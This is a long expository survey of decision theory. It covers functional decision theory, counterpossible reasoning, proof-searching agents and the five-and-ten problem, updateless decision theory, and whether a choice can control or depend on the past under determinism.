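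### A father who faced the same choice

In Schwarz's other case, *Procreation*, an agent is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. She cannot causally influence his choice, whereas a known refuser can influence would-be blackmailers. If FDT recommended having no children, her father might have had none, and she would not exist. She would rather exist miserably than not exist, so Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having the child.

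Suppose that a happy life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 10 and not existing 0. Let m be the chance that her father would have remained childless if FDT had recommended it. Under CDT she compares 100 with 10 and has no child, since her own existence is not in doubt. Under FDT, remaining childless is worth (1 − m) × 100 and having the child is worth 10, so she has the child only if m is above 90%. This part of the dispute is about the size of m, which might be much lower than 90% if her father's circumstances differed enough from hers to give his procedure a different input.

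If m is high enough, a follower of FDT lives miserably, while a follower of CDT whose father followed FDT lives happily. Defenders of FDT reply that the two people face different problems, because only one of them shares a theory with her father. If each had a father who followed her own theory, the follower of CDT would probably never have been born.

Schwarz doubts that FDT does better here in any meaningful statistical sense. Among people who exist, those who remain childless are always happier than they would have been with a child. FDT does better on average only if the average also includes people who were never born and counts not existing as a loss to them. The agent therefore has to choose as if she did not yet know whether she will exist. With the transparent boxes, she could at least have had her policy before the predictor examined her. Nothing about her could have influenced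 her father's choice before she was born, so only logical dependence could connect her decision with his.

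## From 2010: what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different answer

The daughter in *Procreation* has to ask what her father would have done if FDT had recommended having no children. Every FDT calculation contains a counterpossible like this, a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible. If an agent's function in fact returns "one box", it is mathematically impossible for it to return "both boxes", but FDT still needs an account of what would follow if it did.

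Ordinary logic gives too many answers, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason this way when they suppose there is a largest prime and accept whatever follows. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also hold a million dollars and a round square. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, that world might not contain atoms, and so might not contain boxes of money either.

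Yet some counterpossibles seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give an example from computer science. If there were a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are fast to check, much of the internet's encryption would fail. That would still seem true even if someone proved that no such method exists.

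Schwarz also asks how much else would change if FDT's output for one decision problem were different. If its outputs for other problems could change too, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

### Programs that search for proofs

In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev described a program that compares its own possible acts without any theory of counterpossibles. In his LessWrong post *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, the agent and its world are both deterministic programs, and the agent can read the source code of both. The world program calls the agent program and returns the agent's payoff as a number. The world program takes no input, so its output is already fixed, but *Controlling Constant Programs*, another post from 2010, still describes the agent as controlling that output.

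The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns A, the world returns U". It then picks the proved statement with the largest U and returns that A. In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent once to fill the opaque box and once to pay out. The agent can easily prove that it gets $1,000,000 if it returns "one box" and $1,000 if it returns "both boxes", so it returns "one box".

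The second of these statements has a false if-clause, and in formal logic a conditional with a false if-clause is true whatever its other half is. Even so, the agent cannot prove, for example, that two-boxing pays a billion dollars unless its axioms are inconsistent. If it proved that and nothing better, it would take both boxes. The if-clause would then be true, and the world program would have to pay a billion dollars, which it does not do. The statement the agent acts on is always true, because acting on it makes the if-clause true.

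This guarantee does not cover the acts the agent rejects. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined an agent that assigns probabilities to these statements instead of proving them. The agent would get 1,000 for returning 1 and 5 for returning 2, but it gives 99% probability to each of the statements "if I return 1, I get 1" and "if I return 2, I get 5". It therefore returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it could have had. Both statements turn out to be true, the first only because its if-clause is false.

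### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can even prove its way to a bad act. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show this with a program that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. In simplified form:

```
agent:
    search for a long time for a proof that
        (if agent = 5 then world = x) and (if agent = 10 then world = y)
    if a proof turns up in which x is more than y, return 5
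    otherwise return 10

world:
    return whatever agent returns
```

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, though one would expect the search to find no such proof and the agent to take the $10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose someone can prove from certain axioms that if a statement P is provable from them, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable from those axioms. Let P be the statement "if the agent returns 5, the world returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the world returns 0".

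1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search finds a proof. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
2. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false if-clause and is also true.
4. P is therefore true if it is provable. The agent can prove this much by going through steps 1 to 3 itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

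Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no logical error, and P is true. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing. It can prove this only because it takes the $5, and thinking for longer does not help.

The program is slightly rigged, because it returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 by default. An agent that instead acted on the shortest proof comparing the two acts would take the $10, since the genuine proof is very short. But if the world program did the same thing in a more complicated way, the genuine proof would get longer, while the length of the spurious one would hardly change.

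People do not seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this odd belief does her no harm because it is about the worse act, while the program's equally odd belief is about the better one.

### Repairs to the search

An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it will not perform an act, the probability of any result given that act is zero divided by zero. If it leaves a little uncertainty, the probability is defined but may not be sensible. In the cosmic ray case, for example, the agent expects to perform the better act only as a result of brain damage.

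One could also make the agent try each act at random now and then, so that it learns what the act leads to. Demski and Garrabrant object that an act can have different consequences when nobody could have foreseen it. Suppose someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read her character. She would lose the job if she habitually stole, but a single random theft might go unpunished. Similarly, a habitual one-boxer who unpredictably took both boxes would usually get $1,001,000. She would conclude that two-boxing pays, but it would not if she did it regularly.

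*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes another repair, in which the agent defies any proof about what it will do. If it finds a proof that it will take the $5, it takes the $10. If its axioms are consistent, it will therefore never find such a proof, so it cannot rule out the $10 in advance.

Soares and Fallenstein examined two ways to formalise updateless decision theory. The first is a graph like FDT's, with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. They point out that building this graph requires recognising the same algorithm even when it is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. Even a perfect detector of copies would not be enough. Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Its opponent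 does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. To calculate this, the agent needs a graph in which the opponent depends partly on its algorithm and partly on chance. It also needs a rule, which nobody has, for how changing one algorithm's output affects other algorithms that are merely correlated with it.

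Their second formalisation does not use the graph. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that one of its acts leads to that outcome, and it performs the first act for which it finds one. Against an identical opponent, it finds no proof that either act leads to 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. It does not have to locate its copy first, because that is part of finding the proof.

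This agent also avoids the five-and-ten problem. If the axioms proved that it would not perform some act, they would also prove that the act leads to the best outcome on the list, since anything follows from a falsehood. The agent would then perform either that act, contradicting the proof, or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. So either it gets the best outcome, or there are no spurious proofs. But the argument works only when the agent evaluates itself. If it evaluates a program that always returns "low", it may conclude that "medium" would have been that program's best choice, because the program provably never returns "medium".

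Soares and Fallenstein meant this to define a good choice, not to be run, because it requires an imaginary device that can always tell whether a proof exists. It also fails when outcomes depend on chance, or when the axioms are too weak to prove what another agent will do. In such cases the agent would need probabilities conditional on its algorithm's output, which are undefined for any output with probability zero.

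### Supposing something possible instead

Schwarz does not see why an agent has to suppose something impossible. She could instead suppose that she is *the kind of agent who chooses A* in the present problem. Such agents are possible. They might not follow FDT, but Schwarz does not think that matters.

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops a similar idea. If the winning lottery number is 37, it could have been 12, even though the number 37 could not have been the number 12. Similarly, a particular function could not have returned something else, but "the agent's decision procedure" could have been a different function. An agent who does not know which function she runs needs only this second reading. She can ask what would happen if her procedure, whatever it is, were one that returned "one box". Kocurek, who follows CDT, argues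 that this is enough to get FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

The two readings are equivalent only for an agent who is certain that she would still be running the same function even if it returned something else. Few people have that certainty, though someone might gain it through years of therapy or brain scans. A program that can read its own source code might well have it, and FDT was developed with such agents in mind.

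These suppositions leave out the agent's copies. If a program had been the cooperating kind, a predictor who examined it would have noticed. But by the usual rules for such conditionals, a separately compiled twin would still have run the old code. A forecast made before the agent existed would also have been the same, as would the father's choice in *Procreation*. Schwarz's supposition therefore replaces logical dependence with ordinary causation, much like what MacDermott and colleagues call updateless CDT. Kocurek's three test cases don't show the difference, because none involves a twin.

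Kocurek defends a way to make sense of counterpossibles for agents who cannot avoid them. Schwarz had worried that the probabilities would become incoherent, since someone who supposes a contradiction seems to give 100% to both a statement and its negation. Kocurek replies that the agent's word "not" may behave strangely under an impossible supposition, but the theorist's doesn't, and the probabilities still add up for the theorist's "not". To judge a counterpossible, the agent considers other meanings for her terms that would make the if-clause true, and asks whether the conclusion would then be true as well. This shows that the probabilities can be coherent, but not which counterpossibles are true, because the range of possible meanings is vast and which ones are reasonable depends on the context. Applying FDT still requires determining whether the forecast changes along with the agent's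 function.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) avoids counterpossibles by using ordinary probabilities. Its agent is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. If other agents work in a similar way, it assigns a higher probability to their cooperating on the hypothesis that it will cooperate itself. This calculation is well defined and takes similar agents into account. But it treats the agent's own choice as evidence about what others do, so a defender of CDT will object to it as she objects to EDT.

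To include her copies again, an agent could suppose that *every* system running her procedure chooses A. This is also possible, since they could all have run a different procedure. But she then has to know which systems run hers.

### Which systems run the same procedure

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact of the matter about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. In his example, a foreign calculator displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two devices compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if the foreigners use it to mark positive numbers. Nothing about the physical devices settles which description is right. The same applies to a predictor's simulation, so FDT would recommend one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another. On a loose enough standard, part of the US economy might also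 happen to run the agent's algorithm.

Demski replied that other decision theories face the same difficulties, and that FDT is an attempt to confront them. EDT, for instance, has trouble with programs that can prove too much about their own actions. That is true, but applying CDT never requires deciding whether two devices compute the same function.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a practical answer. Two functions are *isomorphic* if they match once their inputs and outputs are relabelled, as the two calculators plainly do. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for parts of the world that are probably isomorphic to its own decision process, using standard methods from programming and science, such as comparing code or searching for an input on which two systems differ. For each match, it works out which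 choice would be best if the other system chose correspondingly, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If the weighted result beats CDT's recommendation, the agent acts on the match. Nobody has found a match with the US economy that an agent could use, so the agent can ignore that possibility.

MacAskill also objects that most predictors would not run the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, a predictor can do better than chance by asking where someone is from. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked. Readers who agree with Neal about prediction by categories will not count this against FDT.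 But the case that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on falls between prediction by categories and running the agent's algorithm. As Neal notes, they describe a predictor who builds an accurate model of the agent, and take that model to contain the agent's own decision function, though a model can be accurate without containing it.

If predictors range from crude to sophisticated, there must be a point at which FDT switches from two boxes to one, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. The 2026 post accepts that there are switches, and finds more than one:

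| How the predictor works | What pragmatic FDT recommends |
|---|---|
| It goes by nationality | Take both, because the choice cannot change the agent's nationality |
| It is a perceptive person with good instincts | Usually take both, because instinct reads the agent too poorly |
| It simulates the agent | Take one, because the simulation chooses the same |
| It simulates the agent, who can tell whether she is in the simulation | Take one if simulated and both if real, for $1,001,000 |

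EDT's advice also switches, at an accuracy of 50.05%, but this is not a problem because the two acts are worth the same at that point. MacAskill's case is awkward because the value of one-boxing jumps by up to a million dollars when a process starts to count as running the agent's algorithm. Weighting each match by its probability makes the value change gradually instead.

This version of FDT solves the calculator problem and avoids counterpossibles. But it implies that there is no single answer to what an agent's choice settles, because agents who are better at finding matches will decide differently. Its author also concedes that it fails against a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing its second-best option.

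### If only exact copies count

A stricter standard would count only systems that run the same code on the same input. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies, and that this control falls sharply as other systems become less like it. They do not know how this would work. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says that without an account of how this control works, FDT reduces to "Self-FDT", which reliably cooperates only with copies that have identical source code.

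Under this standard, the claim covers almost no cases involving human beings. It no longer applies to the ten voters, the woman going to the gym or the father in *Procreation*. It also no longer applies to any predictor who works from a description of how the agent reasons, which probably includes the sender of the termite letter.

It still covers an exact simulation in Newcomb's problem. But in that case the simulation argument usually supports the same choice using only ordinary causation, if the chooser cares about the real chooser's winnings. If she has some sign that she is the real one, the simulation lacks it, so the two have different inputs and are not exact copies in this sense. The remaining distinctive case is the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, where CDT recommends defecting and FDT recommends cooperating.

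The requirement of identical input is easy to violate. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that chooses twice between a red and a green button, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. At the second choice, the experimenter tells it that this is the second. Dai's original updateless theory, UDT 1.0, picks the best response to each observation separately. If the agent thinks the other choice is red with probability r, red is worth 5r and green 10 × (1 − r), so it presses red when r is above two thirds. Without the announcement, the two choices would have the same input, and it would press green. Dai's revised theory, UDT 1.1, avoids the mistake by choosing a whole policy at once.

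Programs can also cooperate without being identical if they can read each other's code. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each copy's choice depends on a proof about the other's. If it is provable that both cooperate, then both do, and by Löb's theorem it follows that this is provable and that they cooperate. The same theorem makes the five-and-ten agent fail. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) uses a version of the theorem for programs that can search only a limited number of proofs. The 2026 post on pragmatic FDT counts such work as progress on the problem it addresses, since earlier programs of this kind cooperated only with opponents whose code was identical. But because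 these programs inspect each other before they choose, they don't support the idea that one's choice settles what similar strangers do.

### A predictor weaker than the agent

Even a clear standard of sameness would leave unsolved a problem that LessWrong users have discussed since 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor". In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a small program, and the agent is a large one that can run the predictor before it chooses. This reveals what is in the opaque box. The agent then treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes, whatever the opaque box contains.

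The predictor cannot simulate such a large agent, but it may not have to. It can prove that the agent will take both boxes whatever the forecast, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not run the predictor might have taken one box and gotten $1 million.

This resembles the transparent boxes, except that the agent learns what is in the box by calculating it. The corresponding remedy would be to choose a policy before calculating, such as "take one box whatever the calculation shows", and stick to it. A proof-searching agent cannot easily do this. It might prove that acting on very long proofs will get it only $1,000, but if its rule is to act on the best proof it has found, it cannot choose to ignore those proofs. Some readers saw nothing new in the problem, arguing that if running the predictor shows that its forecast is already determined,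 then the agent's own choice is determined too, and the choice that matters was made earlier.

A weak predictor can also benefit the agent, as in the last row of the table. It matters whether the predictor runs a simulation that the agent can recognise or proves something general about how the agent will respond.

It is hard to say what the agent should treat as open before it calculates. A version of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a digit of π, so that the agent pays if the digit is even and the predictor rewards it if the digit is odd. The predictor can simulate the agent and show it the other result of a real coin, but a simulated agent can calculate the digit and notice that the predictor is lying. A 2023 draft by Martín Soto, which the commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes, explains that the predictor would have to falsify the part of the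 agent's reasoning that computes the digit. Nobody has a principled way to say which part that is.

### Updateless agents that have no reason to change

Demski and colleagues work on a different weakness. A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors will rewrite itself, so they ask under what conditions an updateless agent would not. They say that a property *tiles* if an agent that has it has no motive to remove it from its later self. They define a self-modifying act as one that forces the agent to respond in a certain way to a certain observation, and prove three results:

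- An agent following UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself, provided that the value of a policy depends only on the behaviour it leads to. But this agent settles everything in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision.
- An agent following UDT 1.0 also never strictly prefers to modify itself, if in addition it faces no coordination problems like the one with the buttons. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the second assumption comes close to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.
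- The third result lets a UDT 1.0 agent trust its later decisions without knowing what they will be. It knows only that they will follow from UDT 1.0. The agent can modify only one response at a time, and it has to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, like a chess player who knows the value of her next move but not the move.

These results bear on whether an updateless agent would approve of itself, but they do not supply a theory of counterpossibles. The agent judges an act by its expected payoff given the statement "I do this". That statement is neither a contradiction nor a certainty as long as the agent has not worked out its own policy, but a program that can read its own code and has time to think may do so.

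Demski and colleagues therefore want a theory for agents that are uncertain about the results of computations. They start from *logical induction*, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Its early probabilities are almost arbitrary, so an agent that stuck to the policy it would have chosen at the outset could be following a nonsensical one.

They illustrate what they want with a counterfactual mugging that uses a biased coin. The predictor asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. The agent first sees some practice tosses, which give it evidence about the bias. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore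 them and pay. An ideal agent would treat the results of its own calculations the same way, using them unless it had a good reason not to.

Nobody has built such an agent. One obstacle is that a complete description of the agent's beliefs is far larger than any statement it has assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification of logical induction that deals with this. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further constraints would make UDT 1.0 workable for such agents.

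## From 2014: whether dependence of the past on a choice is control or causation

Suppose someone solved the problem of counterpossibles and showed that an earlier prediction would have been different if the chooser's procedure had returned a different answer. It would still be unclear whether the chooser causes the prediction, controls it without causing it, or does neither. A follower of CDT would care only about causation.

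### Changing, depending and causing

Nobody in this debate thinks that a choice can *change* the past. A fridge can hold milk on Monday and juice on Friday, but its contents at noon on Monday cannot be milk at first and juice later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who gave this example in 2021, adds that in a deterministic world nobody can change the future in that sense either.

An event *depends counterfactually* on an act if it would have been different had the act been different. An act can cause an event that does not depend on it. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment describes a woman who can press a button before eight o'clock to make a government department improve the world the next morning. She knows that Mary will press another button just after eight, and that the department responds only to the first press. If she presses hers, she causes the improvement, but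 it would have happened anyway. There can also be dependence without causation. If a man sitting at home had driven off at noon, he would have gotten up from his chair shortly before noon, but driving off would not have caused him to get up.

Interventionists hold that one thing causes another if one could change the second by setting the first from outside, as Pearl's "do" operation does. Whether something counts as a cause then depends on what one sets. Suppose someone copies a deterministic program on Monday, and both copies act on Friday.

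| What somebody sets | What happens to the other copy's act | Does this show causation? |
|---|---|---|
| One copy's act, by moving its arm | Nothing | No |
| One copy's procedure, after the copying | Nothing | Only of that copy's own act |
| The original procedure, before the copying | It changes too | Yes, and forwards in time |
| The output of the function both copies compute | It changes too | No, because nobody can set this from outside |

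So an interventionist can say that a procedure *causally* influences predictions and copies only if the agent had it before the predictor examined her or someone copied her. Sjölander's model measures this influence. FDT instead sets the output of a function, but Yudkowsky and Soares need not call dependence on that output causal, since subjunctive dependence is broader than causal dependence.

Another option is to revise the theory of causation. In Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* (2021), a girl and her sister each have a wrapped gift from Santa. One gift contains a toy and the other contains coal. An oracle who can see the future tells the girl that whichever gift she puts a sticker on will be the one with the toy. On Huw Price's means-end view of causation, putting the sticker on her own gift causes Santa to have given her the toy.

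Gallow thinks the chooser controls only her evidence about the gifts, and calls the impression of greater control an "agential illusion". In a simpler case, two boxes each contain $100 if a reliable predictor expected the chooser to take the left one, and $10 if it expected her to take the right one. A follower of EDT would pay $80 to take the left box. A friend who could see $100 in both boxes would think she was wasting the $80.

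### Two whiteboards

Carlsmith thinks there can be real control without causation. His main example is a deterministic program that wants money only for itself. Someone copies it and puts the two copies in identical simulated rooms, so far apart that no signal can pass between them before they choose. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. Each room also has a whiteboard. If one copy wants certain words to appear on the other's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. It could not make the two boards differ, even if someone offered it $10,000,000 to do so.

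The payoffs are the same as Lewis's, and CDT recommends taking the $1,000. Carlsmith objects that CDT reaches this recommendation using figures the program should not believe. If the program is 99% sure that its copy will defect, CDT values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But unless a computer malfunctions, a program that cooperates gets $1,000,000 and one that defects gets $1,000. A defender of CDT can reply, as with the two calculators, that the $10,000 measures only what the act itself would contribute and is not a forecast. As Gallow explains, CDT allows an agent to treat her own choice as evidence when forming beliefs.

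The example also extends to the past. Suppose someone copied the program on Monday and locked a third copy away, and the program chooses on Friday. If someone later runs the third copy on the same inputs, it will do what the program did on Friday. Carlsmith concludes that on Friday the program has some control over what its Monday state was always going to lead to. He relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it.

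This case supports one-boxers better than Newcomb's problem does, because no predictor is rewarding anyone for being irrational. The argument from the well-informed friend also supports CDT less here. If the friend knows that the other copy cooperated, she also knows that this one will, so she cannot expect it to collect an extra $1,000.

But as Carlsmith points out, the control runs equally in both directions, unlike ordinary control, such as a switch's control of a lamp. If someone grabbed one copy's arm and wrote on its board, the other board would not change. The example shows that two working copies cannot write different things, but showing that either copy controls the other takes a further argument.

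Carlsmith thinks the reasoning still holds when the copies differ slightly, such as when one wears a blue hat and the other a red one, as long as their choices remain correlated. But logic no longer guarantees that the choices match, so "control" becomes hard to distinguish from the good news that an agent following EDT seeks. Carlsmith also considers someone reading about First World War prison camps and hoping that the guards were kind. Her kindness might be very weakly correlated with theirs, and he asks whether this gives her some slight reason to be kinder.

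### The person and the algorithm

Soares replied to Carlsmith that the whiteboards seem magical only if "you" refers to one of the two copies. If both copies are in the same state and see the same things, Soares thinks there is no further fact about which one is "you", so the word refers to both. Each body writes on the board in front of it, and no influence has to travel between them.

Most real cases involve less similarity than this, so Soares also distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm, which is much smaller and which she may share with many others. Suppose two people play a stag hunt, a game in which they do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. If both do the same simple calculation and go for the stag, the calculation controls both acts, and neither player controls the other. If they instead each had to draw something to make a child laugh,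 with a bonus for identical drawings, their drawings would probably differ, because a drawing depends on much more of a person than that calculation does.

On this view, the algorithm controls what happens *after* each of its instances. The opaque box is full because an earlier instance of the algorithm, in the predictor's reasoning, returned "one box". The person facing the box controlled this only if an exact copy of her was running earlier. Carlsmith asked whether he controls what his algorithm returns. Soares answered that the algorithm controls what the person does, though he allowed that the two are nearly the same when someone is still wavering between decision theories.

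Carlsmith found this coherent but suspected that they would soon be arguing about words. They largely would be, since both sides recommend cooperating, but the wording affects the program's aims. If "itself" refers to both copies, then a program that wants money for itself should be glad to send the other copy a million dollars, and even CDT recommends cooperating. The example tests CDT only if each copy cares only about its own winnings, as Carlsmith stipulates.

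Soares also makes a claim about the past that goes beyond wording. He thinks that when the hitchhiker at the cash machine imagines keeping his money, the hitchhiker should imagine having died in the desert, provided that the driver judged him correctly. Soares splits the problem into two cases. If the driver was wrong, everyone agrees that the hitchhiker should keep the money. The theories also agree on how to combine the cases, so any disagreement must concern the case in which the driver was right. In that case, the hitchhiker cannot both be in town and keep the money.

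Carlsmith said that an opponent might regard the statement about the desert as simply false, and Soares agreed that this was the right objection. As with the two calculators, the dispute is about whether one may suppose a different act while holding fixed that a prediction of the actual act was correct. Philosophers face the same question about laws of nature, which predict everything if determinism is true.

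### A bet on yesterday

Determinism means that the laws, together with the state of the universe at any one time, fix everything that happens. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, explains why this is awkward for CDT. An agent who follows CDT should hold fixed whatever she cannot cause, such as the laws and what her twin did yesterday. But under determinism the past and the laws allow only one act, so she cannot hold both fixed while supposing she does something else.

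Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014) turned this into a bet. In Kment's version, an agent who is certain of determinism must either raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the statement that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, guarantees that she will keep it down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
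| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

She knows that P is true exactly if she keeps her arm down. So she is certain to win $1 by keeping it down and to lose $1 by raising it. But she cannot causally affect yesterday or the laws, so under CDT she uses the same probability, p, for P whichever act she considers:

- Raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Keep down: p − 10 × (1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising her arm comes out $9 better whatever p is, so CDT recommends the bet that she is sure to lose.

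The calculation relies on Lewis's view of what would have happened if she had acted differently. On that view, history would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle", a violation of the actual laws, would have led to the different act. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, argues instead that the laws would have held and history would have differed all the way back, though usually only in microscopic ways. Tiny differences grow quickly in complex systems such as brains, so a slight change in the distant past could have led to a raised arm today.

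Suppose a follower of CDT accepts Dorr's view. If she raised her arm, yesterday's state would have been one that led to a raised arm, and P would be false. If she kept it down, P would be true. Her figures are now:

- Raise: −$1
- Keep down: +$1

She keeps her arm down and wins. She still picks the act that would have the best outcome, but she has changed her mind about what the outcomes would be.

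Dorr supports the view with the example of Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a law that is true and deterministic. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. If avoiding this matters more to Frank than anything else, CDT recommends whatever he already expects to do, even buying ten lottery tickets, because doing anything else would have required a violation of his law. Dorr's own view oddly implies that a glass of water on Lavinia's lectern would have made her wrong, because she has devoted her career to the claim that the early universe and the laws rule out a glass there. Dorr finds this easier to accept, given what she chose to work on.

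Dorr denies that this dependence is backwards causation. Lewis too has to accept that some earlier events depend on later ones without being caused by them, since his miracle happens slightly before the act. But if the dependence isn't causal, why should it matter to a follower of CDT? Schwarz objects in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that the past would not be favourable *because* the agent kept her arm down, so she would deserve no credit for bringing it about. Ahmed objects that a theory based on such dependence should not be called causal. Brian Hedden also distinguishes counterfactual from causal decision theory, and prefers the former, while Gallow rejects the distinction in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*.

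Schwarz is not convinced that keeping the arm down is right. If the bookmaker settles the bet by watching the agent's arm, the payout depends on her act, and CDT already recommends keeping the arm down. The bet is a problem for CDT only if the payout depends on the state of the universe yesterday. That version looks to Schwarz like Newcomb's problem, and he is inclined to raise his arm.

Gallow shows in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that Dorr's view also leads to bad advice in a different bet. An agent is certain that the universe began in a particular state, c. Bet A pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise, and bet B pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. She should surely take A. But if she accepts Dorr's view and is about to take A, she thinks the universe would have begun differently if she had taken B, and so B would have paid $11. If she is about to take B,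 she thinks A would have paid nothing. B looks $1 better either way, so CDT recommends it and she gets $1 instead of $10.

### Elga's dilemma and three replies

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no adjustment of this sort can give followers of CDT everything they want. He uses two problems with the same two acts and the same agent, who thinks a deterministic theory D is more likely true than not.

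In "Betting on the laws", an agent who cares only about being right raises her hand to affirm Newtonian physics or keeps her hand down to deny it. It seems obvious that she should affirm it. But Williamson and Sandgren (2021) note in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that standard CDT recommends denying it, however confident she is that it is true.

In "Newcomb on the past", H is the statement that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, implies that she will raise her hand. She gets a large prize if H is true, and a small one for keeping her hand down. H being true corresponds to the box being full in Newcomb's problem, so a two-boxer keeps her hand down.

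CDT and EDT both score an act using probabilities that apply supposing the agent performs it. Supposing she raises her hand, let *a* be the probability that D and H are both true, and *b* the probability that H is true and D false. If she keeps her hand down, D and H cannot both be true. In that case, let *d* be the probability that H is true and D false, and *f* the probability that both are false.

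1. Affirming D has to be better than denying it, so a > d + f.
2. Keeping her hand down has to win in the second problem however small the small prize is. Raising it must therefore not make H more probable, so a + b ≤ d.
3. It follows that d ≥ a + b > d + f + b, so b + f would have to be negative, which is impossible for probabilities.

Elga, who favours CDT, does not choose between affirming D, two-boxing on the past and scoring acts in this way.

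Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) treats the laws as a predictor and questions whether the agent must use the same probabilities in both problems. In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken is 75% sure she will stay there and 25% sure she will take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 for her in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so she leans towards staying, which makes her surer that the money is in Hoboken.

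In a separate problem, another predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Going is then always worth $5 more. She therefore stays in the first problem and goes in the second, although she started both with the same probabilities. Elga's algebra shows that no single set of *final* probabilities supports both choices, but it doesn't rule out starting both problems with the same ones. One drawback is that the advice can depend on her starting probabilities. If she had started the first problem more than 40% sure of going, the same process would have led her to go. Fusco would like a version of CDT that can escape such starting points.

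Gallow holds that if the agent had chosen differently, the laws would still have held and the universe would have begun in the same way. Together these imply that she would have acted as she actually did, but Gallow avoids this conclusion by rejecting the rule that whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true. CDT then recommends bet A, and also the sensible bet in a similar case about miracles. The rule is hard to give up, and Schwarz, who calls the theory interventionist in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, is not convinced. Gallow also determines what an act causes before working out what would have happened without it, so this approach cannot be used to show that an act has effects on the past.

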